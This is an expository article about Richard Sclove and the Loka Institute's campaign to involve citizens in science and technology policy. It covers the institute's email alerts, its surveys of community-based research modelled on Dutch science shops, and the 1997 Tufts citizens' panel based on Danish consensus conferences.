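# Richard Sclove and the Loka Institute's campaign for democratic science and technology policy

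## The founding of the Loka Institute and the argument of Democracy and Technology, 1987 to 1995

Richard Sclove is an American writer and activist who founded the Loka Institute, a small nonprofit in Amherst, Massachusetts, to give ordinary citizens a say in decisions about research and technology. From the late 1980s through the 2000s, he and the institute campaigned for this in print, by email and in Washington, and brought European methods of public deliberation to the United States. His book *Democracy and Technology* (1995) sets out the theory behind the campaign. It argues that technologies affect a people's ability to govern itself, so citizens should judge them politically before anyone judges them economically.

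### From nuclear engineering to Amherst

Sclove was, by his own account, a "techno nerd" in high school, but nuclear power made him a critic. In a 1996 radio interview, Democracy Now!'s *Living Democracy*, he recalled that wherever he tried to go to college, someone tried to build a nuclear plant next door. The communities had little enthusiasm for the plants, and he began to ask why anyone could impose them on people who had no say. He took a bachelor's degree in environmental studies at Hampshire College, then talked his way into the nuclear engineering department at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for what he called "a master's degree in anti-nuclear engineering". After working on energy policy in Washington, he took a doctorate in political science, also at MIT, on how to democratise decisions about science and technology. A later biography, CSPO's *Richard Sclove*, adds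 a postdoctoral fellowship in economics at Berkeley, so he had some training in the economic reasoning his book attacks.

Sclove founded the Loka Institute in 1987, according to a note accompanying Sclove (1998), *더 나은 과학기술정책의 형성을 위하여*, the Korean translation of his editorial for the journal *Science*. His own biographies do not give the date. The institute's description of itself, preserved on the blog On the Wilder Side as *The Loka Institute*, derives the name from the Sanskrit *lokasamagraha*, which it translates as "unity or connectedness of the worlds".

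In 1994 the Loka Institute was a small association of scholars and activists with a post office box and an email address at Amherst College. That May Sclove circulated by email Sclove and Scheuer (1994), *The Ghost in the Modem*, an essay he had just published in the *Washington Post* with Jeffrey Scheuer, a New York writer and fellow of the institute. A note at the end asked supporters to make cheques out to the Institute for Policy Studies, a Washington organisation where Sclove also directed a technology project. He also apologised that replies would be slow because the institute's members would be travelling for much of June. Sclove told Democracy Now! that the institute drew attention to how technologies affect people's daily lives and pressed for more democratic decisions about them.

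### Who made technology policy

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's wider social, economic and environmental effects to inform decisions about it. The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) did this work for Congress from 1972. In *Reinventing Technology Assessment*, Sclove (2010) put its budget at about $31 million a year in inflation-adjusted dollars between 1980 and 1995. That paid for 20 to 30 assessments a year, which typically cost between $700,000 and $1.4 million each. The OTA could document one study that helped the government save more than $500 million. Congress closed the office in 1995, the year *Democracy and Technology* came out.

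Sclove later faulted the OTA, a body of experts, for never developing a way to include the informed views of laypeople. In the early 1990s, his complaint was about technology policy as a whole. The Clinton administration and Congress were then assembling a programme to make American companies more competitive, with money for robotics, manufacturing centres, "green" technologies and the "information superhighway". In *Democratizing Technology*, an essay for the *Chronicle of Higher Education*, Sclove (1994) objected that hardly anyone had consulted the citizens, workers and communities whose taxes would help pay for it. He wrote that, by government officials' own account, such decisions were dominated by the Pentagon with its weapons laboratories, elite academic scientists, and business. The Pentagon's role in civilian technology was also growing. Its Technology Reinvestment Project was due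 to receive $474 million that year, more than twice the amount for a comparable programme at the Commerce Department.

The best evidence for the charge is a count that Sclove published in the *Science* editorial. In 1992 and 1993 the House Science Committee held 30 hearings on a large competitiveness bill and heard 120 witnesses. Sclove reported that none of them represented an environmental or labour organisation, or a group that wanted to convert military industry to civilian work. The Democrats controlled Congress at the time, so he could not attribute the omission to Republican hostility.

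### Why democracy comes before economics

In *Democracy and Technology*, Sclove argues that technologies are social structures, as laws are. A road system or a telephone network, besides carrying traffic or calls, does much to determine who meets whom, who depends on whom and who gives the orders. Everyone accepts that a legislature should debate a law before passing it, yet hardly anyone debates technologies as social structures. In a passage quoted in Doughty's (1998) review, Sclove added that popular misunderstanding makes technologies more powerful. People who think of a machine as neutral, or as an unstoppable force, let it affect their society "with only limited social awareness".

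Doughty read Sclove as holding that technology influences a society without wholly determining it. Westhues (1996), in *Review of Richard E. Sclove, Democracy and Technology*, stressed that how democratic a group is also affects which machines it invents and uses, and that those machines then help or hinder democratic relations among its members.

Side effects of this kind can weaken self-government even where a technology works well. In the *Chronicle* essay, Sclove cited historians' findings that American energy, water, sewage, transport and telephone systems had helped weaken local democracy by isolating citizens from decisions. Regional water authorities, for example, greatly improved health in American cities, but they also moved decisions about water from the city to a body further from its voters. Few people would give up the health gains. On Sclove's reasoning, the loss of municipal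 power was still a harm, and planners who had considered it might have looked for a way to provide clean water while keeping cities in charge.

Sclove discussed the interstate highways at greater length in his *Washington Post* essay with Scheuer, subtitled *For Architects of the Info-Highway, Some Lessons From the Concrete Interstate*. Vice President Al Gore had compared the coming information network to the interstates, which his father had championed in the Senate. Sclove and Scheuer accepted the comparison and took it as a warning. When Congress passed the Interstate Highway Act in 1956, they wrote, car sales were slack and the public was not clamouring for new roads; car makers, road builders and property interests had lobbied for them. The act supported freeways that ran straight into city centres, and it reserved petrol taxes for road building while public transport declined. Freeways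 destroyed some poor and minority neighbourhoods and walled in others. As cities and suburbs spread out along the new roads, more people had to buy a car to shop or hold a job. Malls and chain stores then drew trade away from town centres.

Once national companies had replaced a town's shops and employers, the town depended on markets and head offices it could not control. Anyone who wanted to change things had to act at a higher level of politics, where an ordinary resident had less influence than in local politics.

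Sclove and Scheuer's history is one-sided because it omits federal mortgage policy and rising incomes, which also helped build the suburbs. But their argument requires only that the highways moved power away from towns and that a different choice was possible. To support the second point, they could cite Europe and Japan, which had put more money into public transport, and the Americans, rich and poor, who protested against freeways in the 1960s and early 1970s.

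Sclove used such cases to argue for ranking democracy above the narrowly defined costs and benefits that people usually compare when making decisions about technology. He told Democracy Now! that democracy should be "a first-order consideration" because people need it to decide what else matters to them. A community that gives up some self-government for cheaper goods also gives up some of its power to reconsider that choice. Foltz's *Increasing Public Participation in Science and Technology Policy* traces the book's moral basis to Kant's principle that technology may only be a means to human ends, so the cheapest product is not always the best one. In another mid-1990s essay, quoted in Parsons's *Review of "Making Technology Democratic" by Richard E. Scolve*, Sclove feared that productivity would rise while political engagement fell, community bonds loosened and gaps in wealth grew.

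The last step in the argument is that citizens are entitled to take part. Everyone pays for science and technology through taxes and purchases, and everyone lives with the results. In a democracy, Sclove wrote in *Science*, people who pay for an activity and bear its consequences expect a voice in it. Scientists know more about the science, but that gives them no special ethical standing to judge its effects on society. In *Democracy and Technology*, he wrote that many of the most important decisions came out of "a covert politics" inside company headquarters and government bureaucracies, or out of the "tacit politics" of the market. He wanted to replace this with what the political theorist Benjamin Barber calls strong democracy, in which citizens not only vote but also debate and help define the options they choose from.

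He argued in the *Chronicle* that participation could also save money. The chemical company Monsanto spent $300 million developing a synthetic hormone to raise cows' milk production, then faced years of opposition from consumers and family farmers. If the company had involved citizens earlier, it could have learned of the opposition before spending the money. This argument is useful for persuading companies, but citizens would have the same right to a voice even if consulting them were expensive.

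### Criteria for a democratic technology

Sclove judged technologies by their results as well as by how they were chosen, because a town could hold an open vote and still choose a technology that left it less able to govern itself. He looked in particular at their effect on democratic structure, his term for the social and institutional conditions that let people govern themselves. In the book he turned this standard into design criteria, which Foltz described as a series of questions to ask about a technology. The criteria cover government, community life, the workplace and the long-term survival of a society's structures. The good society they imply is decentralised and sustainable, and it uses what advocates call appropriate technology, meaning tools that suit the scale and needs of the community.

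In another passage that Elon University preserved, Sclove applied two of his criteria to online networks. He assumed that a community's boundaries should normally match the territory in which its members hold political power, since neighbours who know one another can govern a place together. A network fails the criterion of *local self-governance* if its users become so involved with distant contacts that they lose the collective capacity to run the places where they live. It fails the criterion of *egalitarian empowerment* if people with good equipment can lobby their senators online while their poorer neighbours cannot. Both criteria depend on effects that citizens can look for, and the same network could pass in one town and fail in another.

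The workplace matters for the same reason. A technology that trains people to take orders all day affects them politically, even if no government is involved. Sclove pointed out in the *Chronicle* that secretaries and key-punch operators, most of them women, were among the workers most exposed to computerised surveillance and repetitive motion injuries.

Sclove's standard example of a community that already asks such questions is the Old Order Amish. They have adopted some modern devices that they expected to strengthen their community and turned down others that they expected to harm it, although outsiders tend to think they reject modern technology wholesale.

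Sclove also insisted that people should judge technologies in combination. Separate assessments of cars, air conditioners and television would find mostly private benefits and a few familiar harms such as noise and accidents. Together, he told Democracy Now!, they broke down much of community life. Cars made streets noisy and dangerous to linger in, while air conditioning and television drew people indoors. As people spent fewer evenings outside, neighbours lost much of the casual contact through which they come to know one another and act together, an outcome no household had chosen. The claim is plausible but hard to test, because these technologies spread over the same decades as many other changes in American life, and Sclove offered no measurements that would separate their effects.

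### The internet in the mid-1990s

With the internet, Sclove could apply the method before a technology was established. He organised by email and counted himself among the "email junkies". He thought online contact was good when it supplemented a strong face-to-face life, but he worried that people would spend the time they used to give to family and neighbours alone in front of a screen.

In 1996 Sclove also predicted what he called a "cybernetic Walmart effect", in which the commercial internet would draw revenue out of local economies just as large stores on the edge of town had taken trade from downtown shops. He considered this a political harm as much as an economic one, because a community can exert some control over local businesses through its own institutions but very little over distant ones. Many public interest groups were concerned with who would get access, but Sclove thought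 it was more urgent to ask what people would get access to. Corporations were building the system for profit, and the public had no part in its design.

Sclove and Scheuer proposed three remedies in 1994. The federal government should require social trials of alternative electronic services, with an evaluation of each. It might also put a modest tax on electronic home shopping and spend the revenue on local community-building. Laypeople should take part in the decisions, as they did in Denmark's consensus conferences, where about 15 laypeople question experts in public and write an advisory report. The trials were the most practical of these ideas because telephone and media companies already ran market trials before investing tens of billions of dollars in a new system. Sclove suggested that independent evaluators study the social consequences in the same test towns at small extra cost.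 A market trial can show whether people will buy a service, but not what happens to a town once most of its people have bought it. A short social trial might miss some of those effects too, since habits and local shopping streets change slowly.

He was just as cautious about putting democracy online. He warned that electronic town meetings would lose the intimacy of meeting in one room and make manipulation by elites easier, according to Scott London's review of the book, excerpted by Elon University. But he acknowledged that online communities could counter local narrow-mindedness and give isolated or marginalised people more power, if citizens fought for systems with those aims.

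This mixture of hope and suspicion set Sclove apart from technology's louder supporters and opponents. Newt Gingrich, the Republican Speaker of the House and a self-described futurist, urged Americans to embrace technological change. The Unabomber, who sent bombs to people he associated with modern technology, wanted to destroy it. Sclove thought both men made the mistake of treating technology as a single unstoppable force that people must love or hate as a whole, and overlooked the human institutions that choose one design over another. Disabled people had shown how much choice there was. Officials had claimed that public transport could not accommodate wheelchairs, but lobbying by disabled people led to designs that did, and that also suited shopping trolleys and prams.

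### Reception and objections

The American Political Science Association gave *Democracy and Technology* its Don K. Price Award in 1996 as the year's best book on science, technology and politics. Westhues compared it to E. F. Schumacher's *Small Is Beautiful*, the 1973 classic of human-scale economics, and thought its detailed critique of economic reasoning made it an original work. A professor himself, he found it sobering that Sclove was not one. Doughty liked the book's moderation and its working examples, such as the cooperative networks of small manufacturers in northern Italy. Foltz considered it the best argument to date for taking control of technology back from experts. All three reviewers already wanted more participation, so their praise is weak evidence that the book could persuade an economist or an engineer who did not.

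Foltz still had two complaints. One was that Sclove made a compelling case for local action and then spoiled it with a vast plan for national governments and international business. Sclove has the stronger argument here. Congress passed the Interstate Highway Act under pressure from lobbyists, and a town that confined itself to local politics would have faced the results only when construction began.

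In the other, deeper complaint, Foltz argued that if participation is the key, the shape of a democratic society has to emerge from what communities decide, and a theorist cannot set it beforehand. Sclove's best answer is in the abstract of a later National Science Foundation project at the institute, which is reproduced on Grantome, a database of research grants. It describes his criteria for democratic technologies as "contestable", a first draft for citizens to debate, refine and then apply. The project was meant to find a procedure for doing so.

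That answers the charge that he wanted to impose a blueprint, but it doesn't settle what happens if citizens debate the criteria and reject them. Suppose a town understands what air conditioning and television do to its street life and still prefers to stay indoors. Either the town's decision stands and the criteria are only advice, or someone else can overrule the town. Sclove could reply that constitutions already stop majorities from abolishing elections, and that a technology that destroys self-government should be restricted in the same way. That reply works for extreme cases, but most technologies weaken self-government only a little and also do people some good. In those cases, supporters of the criteria would have to persuade citizens to follow them.

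Markets pose a more practical problem, because private companies choose most new products and do so by expected profit. A company that dropped a profitable product because a panel of citizens disliked it could lose ground to a competitor that kept selling its own. Sclove replied that government has more leverage than it uses. The federal government was spending about $72 billion a year on research and development in 1996. Congress could tie tax credits for business research to social goals such as good jobs, and it could require a statement of social and political impact before anyone introduced or imported a major innovation. In the book he went further and wanted large corporations to reorganise themselves into federations of largely self-governing, democratic divisions. When Amy Goodman, the host of Democracy Now!, asked how likely independent evaluators were to join the companies' market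 trials, one of his mildest proposals, he answered: "Politically, not probable." He said it would happen when activists could mobilise a popular movement to insist on it.

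## Email networks and research for communities, from the mid-1990s

The Loka Institute tried to build a popular movement with a small staff and whatever interns and volunteers it could find. Email let it reach sympathisers at almost no cost. The institute also gave them a more concrete cause than reforming technology policy in Congress, namely research centres that would take their questions from community groups.

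### Loka Alerts and FASTnet

The institute's main bulletin was the Loka Alert, an essay or call to action that it emailed free, on average no more than once a month. Some people received one unasked, as a trial, and had to write back if they did not want another. Sclove (1997) began one of these trial alerts, *Science, Inc. versus Science-for-Everyone*, with the premise behind most of the series, that science and technology had become crucial in shaping the modern world and that it was both desirable and feasible to let more kinds of people influence decisions about them. Readers could accept this premise without agreeing with, or even having read, *Democracy and Technology*.

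Loka asked readers to repost its alerts widely, and some did. Joseph Carson forwarded one by Sclove to a list of the American Scientific Affiliation, an association of Christians in science. In May 1999 Phil Agre, who ran an email news service from the University of California, Los Angeles, sent his readers another alert, Bereano (1999), *Report on a Danish "Citizen Consensus Conference" on Genetically Engineered Foods*. It then reached nettime, a list for criticism of internet culture. Forwarding took the tiny office's alerts well beyond its own list, but mainly to people who already followed science or technology closely. Probably few of them were the residents and workers Sclove most wanted to involve.

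Readers who wanted to do more could join FASTnet, the Federation of Activists on Science and Technology Network, a moderated email discussion list that Sclove had founded. They joined by sending one message to an automated address. FASTnet let activists write to one another, while the alerts went only from the institute to its readers. Sclove told Democracy Now! that the institute's discussion groups were "very action-oriented".

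His own alert, dated 24 July 1997, responded to news of a study that the firm CHI Research had done for the National Science Foundation (NSF). The study found that American patents often cited government-funded research, and the *New York Times* concluded that cutting federal research would damage the economy. Sclove replied that many companies take out patents to protect slight improvements or to suppress competing inventions, so a patent is poor evidence of innovation. The study's principal author, Francis Narin, also agreed when Sclove asked him that much research has both public and private funding. Government might therefore have paid for only a small part of some research that the study credited to it.

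Sclove's larger objection was that commercial innovation often fails to serve the public good. Consumers can choose only among the products on sale. They have no such choice over military technology or research priorities, and poor people have little influence in a market. He guessed that the public would choose more research on preventive and alternative medicine, organic farming and public transport, and less on weapons and machines that replace workers. As evidence he cited a finding that Americans visited practitioners of alternative medicine more often than primary care doctors, while the National Institutes of Health gave alternative medicine less than a thousandth of its $12.7 billion budget. This is weak support, because he had just argued that purchases are a poor guide to what people want from research, and someone who pays an acupuncturist may not want the government to study acupuncture.

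He proposed a levy of 1 per cent on all research and development to pay for public involvement. The levy would have raised $1.8 billion a year from national spending of $180 billion. He asked readers only to repost the alert, urge newspapers to publish critics of science as they publish film critics, join the discussion groups or apply for an internship. He named no bill to support or official to write to, so the alert was better suited to spreading an argument than to putting pressure on anyone.

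The institute got a hearing among science policy specialists. In December 1998 Sclove was one of five main speakers at a symposium of the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In a report summarising the discussions, the association recommended that Congress seek advice from affected communities and examine community-based research. The institute announced this as an endorsement of its agenda, though the recommendation may owe something to Sclove's presence at the symposium.

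### How a Dutch science shop works

Community-based research is done by, with or for a community on questions the community has raised. The institute's model was the science shop, a Dutch university centre that does research at the request of citizens' groups, unions and local governments. The first opened in 1974 at the University of Utrecht, according to Raloff's *Democratizing Science* (1998). Meertens and Nieman recounted in *The Amsterdam Science Shop* (1979) that the University of Amsterdam's shop grew out of the student movement. Its founders wanted less powerful groups to benefit from university research too.

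A group brings the shop a question, which may be too broad to study. The staff, often four to ten people at a larger shop, work with the group to narrow it to something a student can handle, then find a faculty supervisor. The student does the research, often for university credit and sometimes as a thesis. The group receives the results free, but commercial clients have to pay. Sclove and Scammell (2007) argued in *Community-Based Research*, an article first published in 1998, that the extra cost is minimal because the students and professors would be doing similar work anyway.

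Smaller shops specialise in one subject and are more likely to supervise the research themselves. The University of Groningen had nine of these. At its chemistry shop, the largest, a typical project took about four weeks and was little more than a thorough search of published research. Such searches can still be useful. One Dutch chemistry shop, for example, found ways to make polycarbonate windows without chlorinated chemicals.

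In 1996 Sclove told Democracy Now! that the 13 Dutch universities had 50 of these centres, which did about 2,500 studies a year. He said the United States would have to do 42,000 to match that rate for its population, which was about 17 times that of the Netherlands. The Dutch total is less certain. Two years later Raloff put it at about 2,000, as did Sclove and Scammell, which would lower the American equivalent to 34,000. Both totals count a month of library work and a year of fieldwork as one study each.

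### The 1998 study of American centres

Nobody knew how much research of this kind went on in the United States. Sclove described the Dutch shops in the *Chronicle of Higher Education* in March 1995 and challenged educators to create an American equivalent. Several dozen people wrote to say they were already doing something similar. He followed up their letters and compiled a first catalogue of about 50 centres, most of which had known almost nothing of one another.

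In 1998 the institute published *Community-Based Research in the United States*, by Sclove, Madeleine Scammell and a third author, Holland. Over 18 months they identified about 75 centres or programmes that routinely did such research, prepared case studies and compared the American centres with the Dutch ones. In one case, the Center for Neighborhood Technology in Chicago brought local environmentalists and small metalworking firms together to work out how the firms could comply with new environmental rules. Sclove credited the project with helping to save thousands of jobs in low-income neighbourhoods.

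The American centres had little in common. Raloff described the Alaska Boreal Forest Council, some 120 families who interviewed experts and did their own surveys because they wanted logging to create more jobs and do less damage. The Childhood Cancer Research Institute in Massachusetts had three half-time employees and did most of its work far from the state, some of it with Native American tribes downwind of the Nevada nuclear test site.

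Sclove's summary of the report appeared in *Public Interest Science* (1998), a newsletter of the Science and Environmental Health Network. The report estimated "crudely" that Americans carried out 400 to 1,200 community research projects a year. A typical project cost about $10,000, while conventional ones often cost from $50,000 to $1 million. The report put total spending at about $10 million, or roughly 0.005 per cent of the more than $200 billion the country spent on research and development. At $10,000 each, that would pay for 1,000 projects, near the top of the estimated range.

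They estimated that a system as comprehensive and accessible as the Dutch one would cost about $450 million a year. That is close to the price of 42,000 projects at $10,000 each. The $450 million was 45 times current spending but less than a quarter of one per cent of national spending on research and development. Sclove called the choice "kind of a no-brainer" and noted that PepsiCo was spending $50 million to reinvent the Doritos tortilla chip. He wanted a nationwide network of centres and sometimes imagined it becoming the core of a new, decentralised system of national laboratories.

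His case also depended on unmet demand. Centres said they had to turn down many requests, and the Environmental Protection Agency had funded only 16 of the 156 proposals to one of its community research programmes in 1995 and 1996. However, the centres had an interest in reporting high demand, and the figures don't indicate how many of the rejected projects would have helped anyone.

### The Community Research Network

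The institute had launched the Community Research Network in 1995 to put such centres in touch with one another and help start new ones. *Community Based Research*, a student guide (Sudhir and Martin del Campo 1998), described the network as loosely structured. The network offered a searchable web directory, discussion groups, a collection of readings and a series of conferences that began with a planning meeting in July 1996. Sclove hoped that centres would learn from one another's mistakes. He also said that the institute had directly inspired efforts to set up centres in Israel and South Korea and a network across Canada.

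The third annual conference took place at Morehouse College in Atlanta from 15 to 18 June 2000. According to the conference literature, the number of projects and the money available had more than doubled since 1996. Boudreau, Murphy and Recchia (2000), three Canadians who attended, described the sessions in *Third Annual Community Research Network Conference*. In one of the more useful sessions, an evaluator discussed a failed local project that had not trained its community members or made its goals clear to them, and had no pressing issue to draw people in.

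Boudreau, who came from an inshore fishermen's association, complained that the conference had many academics and funders but very few community members. She met only one besides herself, although the organisers had awarded 80 scholarships. People in one discussion group asked the institute to work with a more racially diverse range of people and objected that the field's terminology still came "from the top down".

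The institute tried to address the imbalance between researchers and communities with written guidelines. In January 2000, more than 65 people from communities, universities, government agencies and other organisations met in Washington to outline a manual for participatory health research. Taylor and Scammell (2000), in *Guidelines for community-based participatory research*, explained that the manual was meant for partners negotiating their roles in a project and for funders, who can make fair terms a condition of a grant.

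By March 2001 the institute had new leaders and different priorities. In *U. S. Science and Technology Policy*, a Loka Alert, Chopyak (2001) listed the priorities as assessing science policy, educating citizens and creating ways for them to take part. She did not mention the Community Research Network. Her example of an international network was a project funded by the European Union, with partners in nine countries, including the United States, to lay the groundwork for a network of science shops. The project's Living Knowledge conference in Belgium that January drew about 120 people from 20 countries. The United States never built the $450 million system, while in Europe the European Commission counted more than 60 science shops at the end of 2001, according to *Science Shops in Europe*.

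### How well community-based research works

Money was the most immediate difficulty, and more than half the centres in the 1998 study worried that they would have to close for lack of it. The typical project was cheap partly because volunteers and students did much of the work, and the Dutch shops could also draw on professors whose salaries the universities already paid. Most American centres had only loose ties to a university and could not count on that subsidy. The founders of Australia's first science shop had tried to stay independent, and their $20,000 venture lasted 27 months. One of them, Gabriele Bammer, later thought that a university connection would have made it look more respectable to funders. Daryl Chubin, an NSF official on the Loka board, saw another obstacle in federal agencies' preference for big problems within one discipline, since communities tended to bring small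 ones that crossed several.

Students and professors also work to an academic calendar, which may not suit the community or the problem. A student with four weeks to spare could not have done the work in Sclove and Scammell's main example, Woburn, Massachusetts, where children were contracting leukaemia at alarming rates. State officials refused to test the water, so families gathered evidence themselves and enlisted scientists from Harvard. Their lawsuit ended in an $8 million settlement.

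The best evidence on who controls the research comes from public health. *Community-Based Participatory Research*, a review for the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, covered 60 studies in the United States and Canada. Communities helped recruit or keep participants in 50 of them but helped set priorities or form hypotheses in only 28. Only 14 studies mentioned community involvement in writing the proposal, and researchers often applied for a grant before they involved the community. By Sclove's standard, many of these projects were done in the wrong order, because the community was supposed to raise the question.

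The reviewers' findings on scientific quality were more encouraging. On a scale of 1 to 3, they gave 12 completed trials of health programmes an average of 2.3 for research quality and 2.2 for community participation. There was little sign that stronger participation went with weaker science. Eleven of the 12 trials reported that involving the community had improved the programme, but only two reported better outcomes. Three of the 60 studies in the full review led to a demonstrable change in public policy. The reviewers found no data on cost-effectiveness, so they could not say whether this research gave better value than conventional research, as Sclove believed it did.

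A group with a grievance does not always get the answer it wants from its own research, though critics might suspect otherwise. In another Massachusetts town, residents feared that a landfill was causing cancer. Volunteers who called themselves the "Death Squad" went through the town's death records, and a retired engineer entered the data on his home computer. Richard Clapp, an epidemiologist who ran a science shop in Boston, showed him how to analyse them. They found no excess of leukaemia deaths around the landfill.

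A speaker from Groningen told the Atlanta conference that opponents had often dismissed studies done for a single organisation as partisan. Her centre had begun inviting everyone with a stake in a question to a public forum, where students presented data from all sides. This made the findings harder to dismiss, but the group that had brought the question now had to share control of the discussion with its opponents.

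## The 1997 citizens' panel on telecommunications and the 2002 scenario workshop

Community-based research let people raise their own questions but gave them no part in the decisions Congress and federal agencies made about technology. To involve them in those decisions, Sclove looked to Denmark, where a public body had been asking laypeople for advice on technology since 1987. The Loka Institute helped bring the Danish consensus conference to Massachusetts in 1997 and the Danish scenario workshop in 2002.

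### How a Danish consensus conference works

The Danish parliament created the Danish Board of Technology to assess technologies and encourage public debate about them. Guston's *Evaluating the Impact of the First U.S. Citizens' Panel* (1998) traces the board's consensus conferences to the US National Institutes of Health, which in 1977 began holding conferences at which medical experts tried to settle disputed questions, starting with breast cancer screening. The Danes kept the name but replaced the experts with laypeople and widened the subject to technology in general.

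Sclove described the procedure in his 2010 report. The board picks a topic that parliament will soon have to deal with, broader than the toxicity of a single chemical but narrower than a national environmental strategy. A steering committee oversees the work and might include an academic scientist, an industry researcher, a trade unionist, someone from a public interest group and one of the board's project managers. To find the lay panel, the board advertises in newspapers or writes to a random sample of 2,000 people, and anyone interested replies with a one-page letter. The board chooses about 15 of the 100 to 200 people who reply. Those chosen roughly reflect the Danish population and have no special knowledge of the topic or stake in it, but they are not a random sample, since all of them cared enough to write.

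The panel meets for two weekends before it appears in public. On the first weekend, a neutral facilitator helps the members discuss a background paper checked by the steering committee and begin to draw up questions. The board uses these questions to choose the experts, who include scientists, specialists in ethics or social science, and representatives of interested groups. On the second weekend, the panel reads more and refines its questions. The board then asks the experts to prepare short answers in plain language.

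The public forum takes four days and meets in the parliament building. On the first day, each expert speaks for 20 to 30 minutes and takes questions. On the second day, the panel cross-examines all the experts together, so it can press them on points where they disagree. The experts then leave, and the panel spends the rest of that day and all of the third day writing its report, which is usually 15 to 30 pages long. On the last day, the experts may correct only factual errors, and the panel presents its report to the press.

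Despite the method's name, the panel does not have to agree on everything. The board asks it to look for agreement because even a divided parliament can adopt only one policy on an issue. The reports often list points on which panel members still differed. American organisers preferred the name "citizens' panel", which does not imply that members must agree.

Although the reports are only advisory, Sclove credited the conferences of the late 1980s with influencing three decisions by the Danish parliament. Parliament limited the use of genetic screening in hiring and insurance, kept genetically modified animals out of the government's first biotechnology research programme, and banned food irradiation for everything except dry spices. Guston, citing a study of Danish conferences by Simon Joss, also mentioned legislation that followed the 1989 conference on the human genome. Neither Sclove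 nor Guston could show what parliament would have done without the conferences.

The board also subsidised more than 600 local debates on biotechnology. In 1991 a European Commission study found that Danes were more likely than other Europeans to understand and support their own country's biotechnology policies. Sclove saw this as a benefit of the conferences and debates, although Denmark's long tradition of popular education may explain part of it.

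To find out what laypeople add to expert advice, Sclove compared the Danish panel's 1989 report on the human genome with a 1988 report by the OTA, Congress's expert agency. The OTA's chapter on social and ethical questions took up 11 of 218 pages, and nothing of substance from it reached the summary, which was usually all that members of Congress read. The Danish panel began its report with these questions. Fourteen of its 15 members wanted a law against most screening of fetuses for conditions such as colour blindness. Sclove chose the comparison himself, but he took the OTA report from a division that the agency's staff considered one of its best on ethics. He acknowledged that the OTA supplied much more technical detail.

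Sclove listed 24 Danish conferences held between 1987 and 2005. The board had held no more by 2010, because parliament had cut its budget and the method had become too expensive. The board still consulted citizens in other ways.

### The panel at Tufts University

In a 1995 article that Elon University excerpted, Sclove predicted that someone would try the Danish method in the United States and wondered only when and where. He helped organise the first attempt, the Citizens' Panel on Telecommunications and the Future of Democracy, which met at Tufts University, just outside Boston, from 2 to 4 April 1997.

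The National Science Foundation contributed $15,000 to the project, which its grant abstract calls "exploratory and high risk", since a method that worked in a small, homogeneous country might fail in a large, diverse one. The organisers' two procedural goals were to show that Americans could deliberate as successfully as Europeans and that others could easily repeat the process and make it part of policymaking. Their partners and sponsors included a Tufts programme on public issues, the Massachusetts Foundation for the Humanities, *Technology Review* magazine and the University of Massachusetts. Guston put the total budget at about $64,000. Britain's consensus conference had cost about $150,000, but its organisers had to transport and house people from all over the country.

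Student volunteers telephoned about 1,000 numbers from a random list for Greater Boston and found 125 people who might take part. They sent each a questionnaire and an article by Sclove on the potential of consensus conferences. Nine panellists came from these calls. The organisers found the other six through posters, community activists and local organisations, because they wanted more variety in race, age, education and experience with computers. Panellists received $100 a day for seven days' work, plus food and transport.

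The 15 panelists included a retired corrections officer, an engineer and two unemployed people. One was living in a homeless shelter, according to the Co-Intelligence Institute's *Ordinary Folks Recommend Good Policy*. Six had never used the internet. During the two preparatory weekends they had lessons in using the internet and in telecommunications policy, and chose four subjects: access to the internet, education, rules on content and standards, and how to govern the new technologies. The staff approached about 100 experts to get 16 speakers, seven from companies, four from universities, three from government and two from nonprofit organisations.

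The panel heard ten hours of testimony over two days and presented a four-page statement on the third morning. The panellists called for protection of privacy on the internet, mandatory community involvement in telecommunications policy, and a requirement that high-tech companies return a percentage of their earnings to communities and nonprofit organisations. The *Boston Globe*'s reporter thought the statement leaned noticeably to the left. One member of the steering committee took it as proof of the panel's independence, because the panel had favoured the public interest after hearing so many speakers from industry. But the organisers had found six of the panellists partly through activists and community organisations, which may also have affected the result.

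The organisers had to leave out the joint cross-examination that takes up the second day in Denmark, because they could not pay the experts a fee and most would not commit to two days. The panellists could question each speaker but could not put one expert's claims to another while everyone was in the room.

Three speakers made similar, enthusiastic cases for computers in schools, and nobody presented the case against. A member of the organising group was convinced afterwards that there was no evidence that computers improved learning, and complained that the panel had "joined the rush to hardwire every school". Sclove later recommended that panels hear at least three very different expert opinions on every contested issue. He acknowledged that nobody could know whether a better balance of speakers would have changed the panel's conclusions.

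Six of the 12 steering committee members, including Sclove, also testified as experts. A steering committee is supposed to ensure that the panel hears a fair selection of views, but members who testify have an interest in the outcome. Sclove had helped organise the panel, and recruits had read his article in favour of the method before they met.

No public body had asked for this panel's advice, whereas the Danish board works for a parliament. The organisers tried to involve Vice President Gore, the head of the federal telecommunications agency and the chairwoman of a House subcommittee on technology, but instead got an aide to the local congressman, Edward Markey, and the agency's liaison with Congress. The timing was also poor, because Congress had passed the Telecommunications Act in February 1996, more than a year earlier, and regulators were working out detailed rules. The staff told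 the panellists which decisions were coming up, but the panellists chose to discuss other things.

### What the panel changed

David Guston, who taught public policy at Rutgers University, attended the public sessions. The organisers had no money left for an evaluation, so he offered to have his graduate class do one. In autumn 1997, seven to nine months after the panel, his students interviewed 37 people by telephone, including 14 of the 15 panellists. They asked about four kinds of impact: on public decisions, on policymakers' general thinking, on what the experts and organisers had learned, and on the knowledge of laypeople inside and outside the panel.

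Nobody could name a law, regulation or budget that the panel had affected. Markey said publicly that he hoped others would repeat the process, but two of his staff told the interviewers that the report was not timely enough for Congress to use. None of the three congressional aides interviewed had learned anything about telecommunications from the report.

Guston found more interest in the method itself. A member of the steering committee briefed three federal agencies, and one of them, the White House Council on Environmental Quality, asked about planning a panel on an environmental issue. Two foundations considered similar panels on other subjects, but the money never came. Students at McMaster University in Canada, inspired partly by the Tufts panel, ran a small $1,825 panel on compulsory laptops. Guston also surveyed two activist lists by email and got 12 replies. Six respondents said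 the panel had influenced their thinking about citizens' role in technical issues. Most had heard of the panel through a Loka Alert, which then went to about 9,000 addresses, and they tended to say that the panel confirmed what they already believed.

Similarly, only three of the 20 experts and organisers interviewed had learned anything about telecommunications, but 11 had learned something about public participation, chiefly that ordinary people could make reasoned judgements. Many of them had favoured participation from the start. One who was less impressed said such panels "are nice but reveal no special insight".

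The 14 panellists' own answers were warmer about the experience than about its results:

| What the panellists told Guston's students | Number out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Would be very likely to join another panel | 14 |
| Thought such panels could rebuild trust and links with government | 12 |
| Had advised family, friends or neighbours on the issues | 10 |
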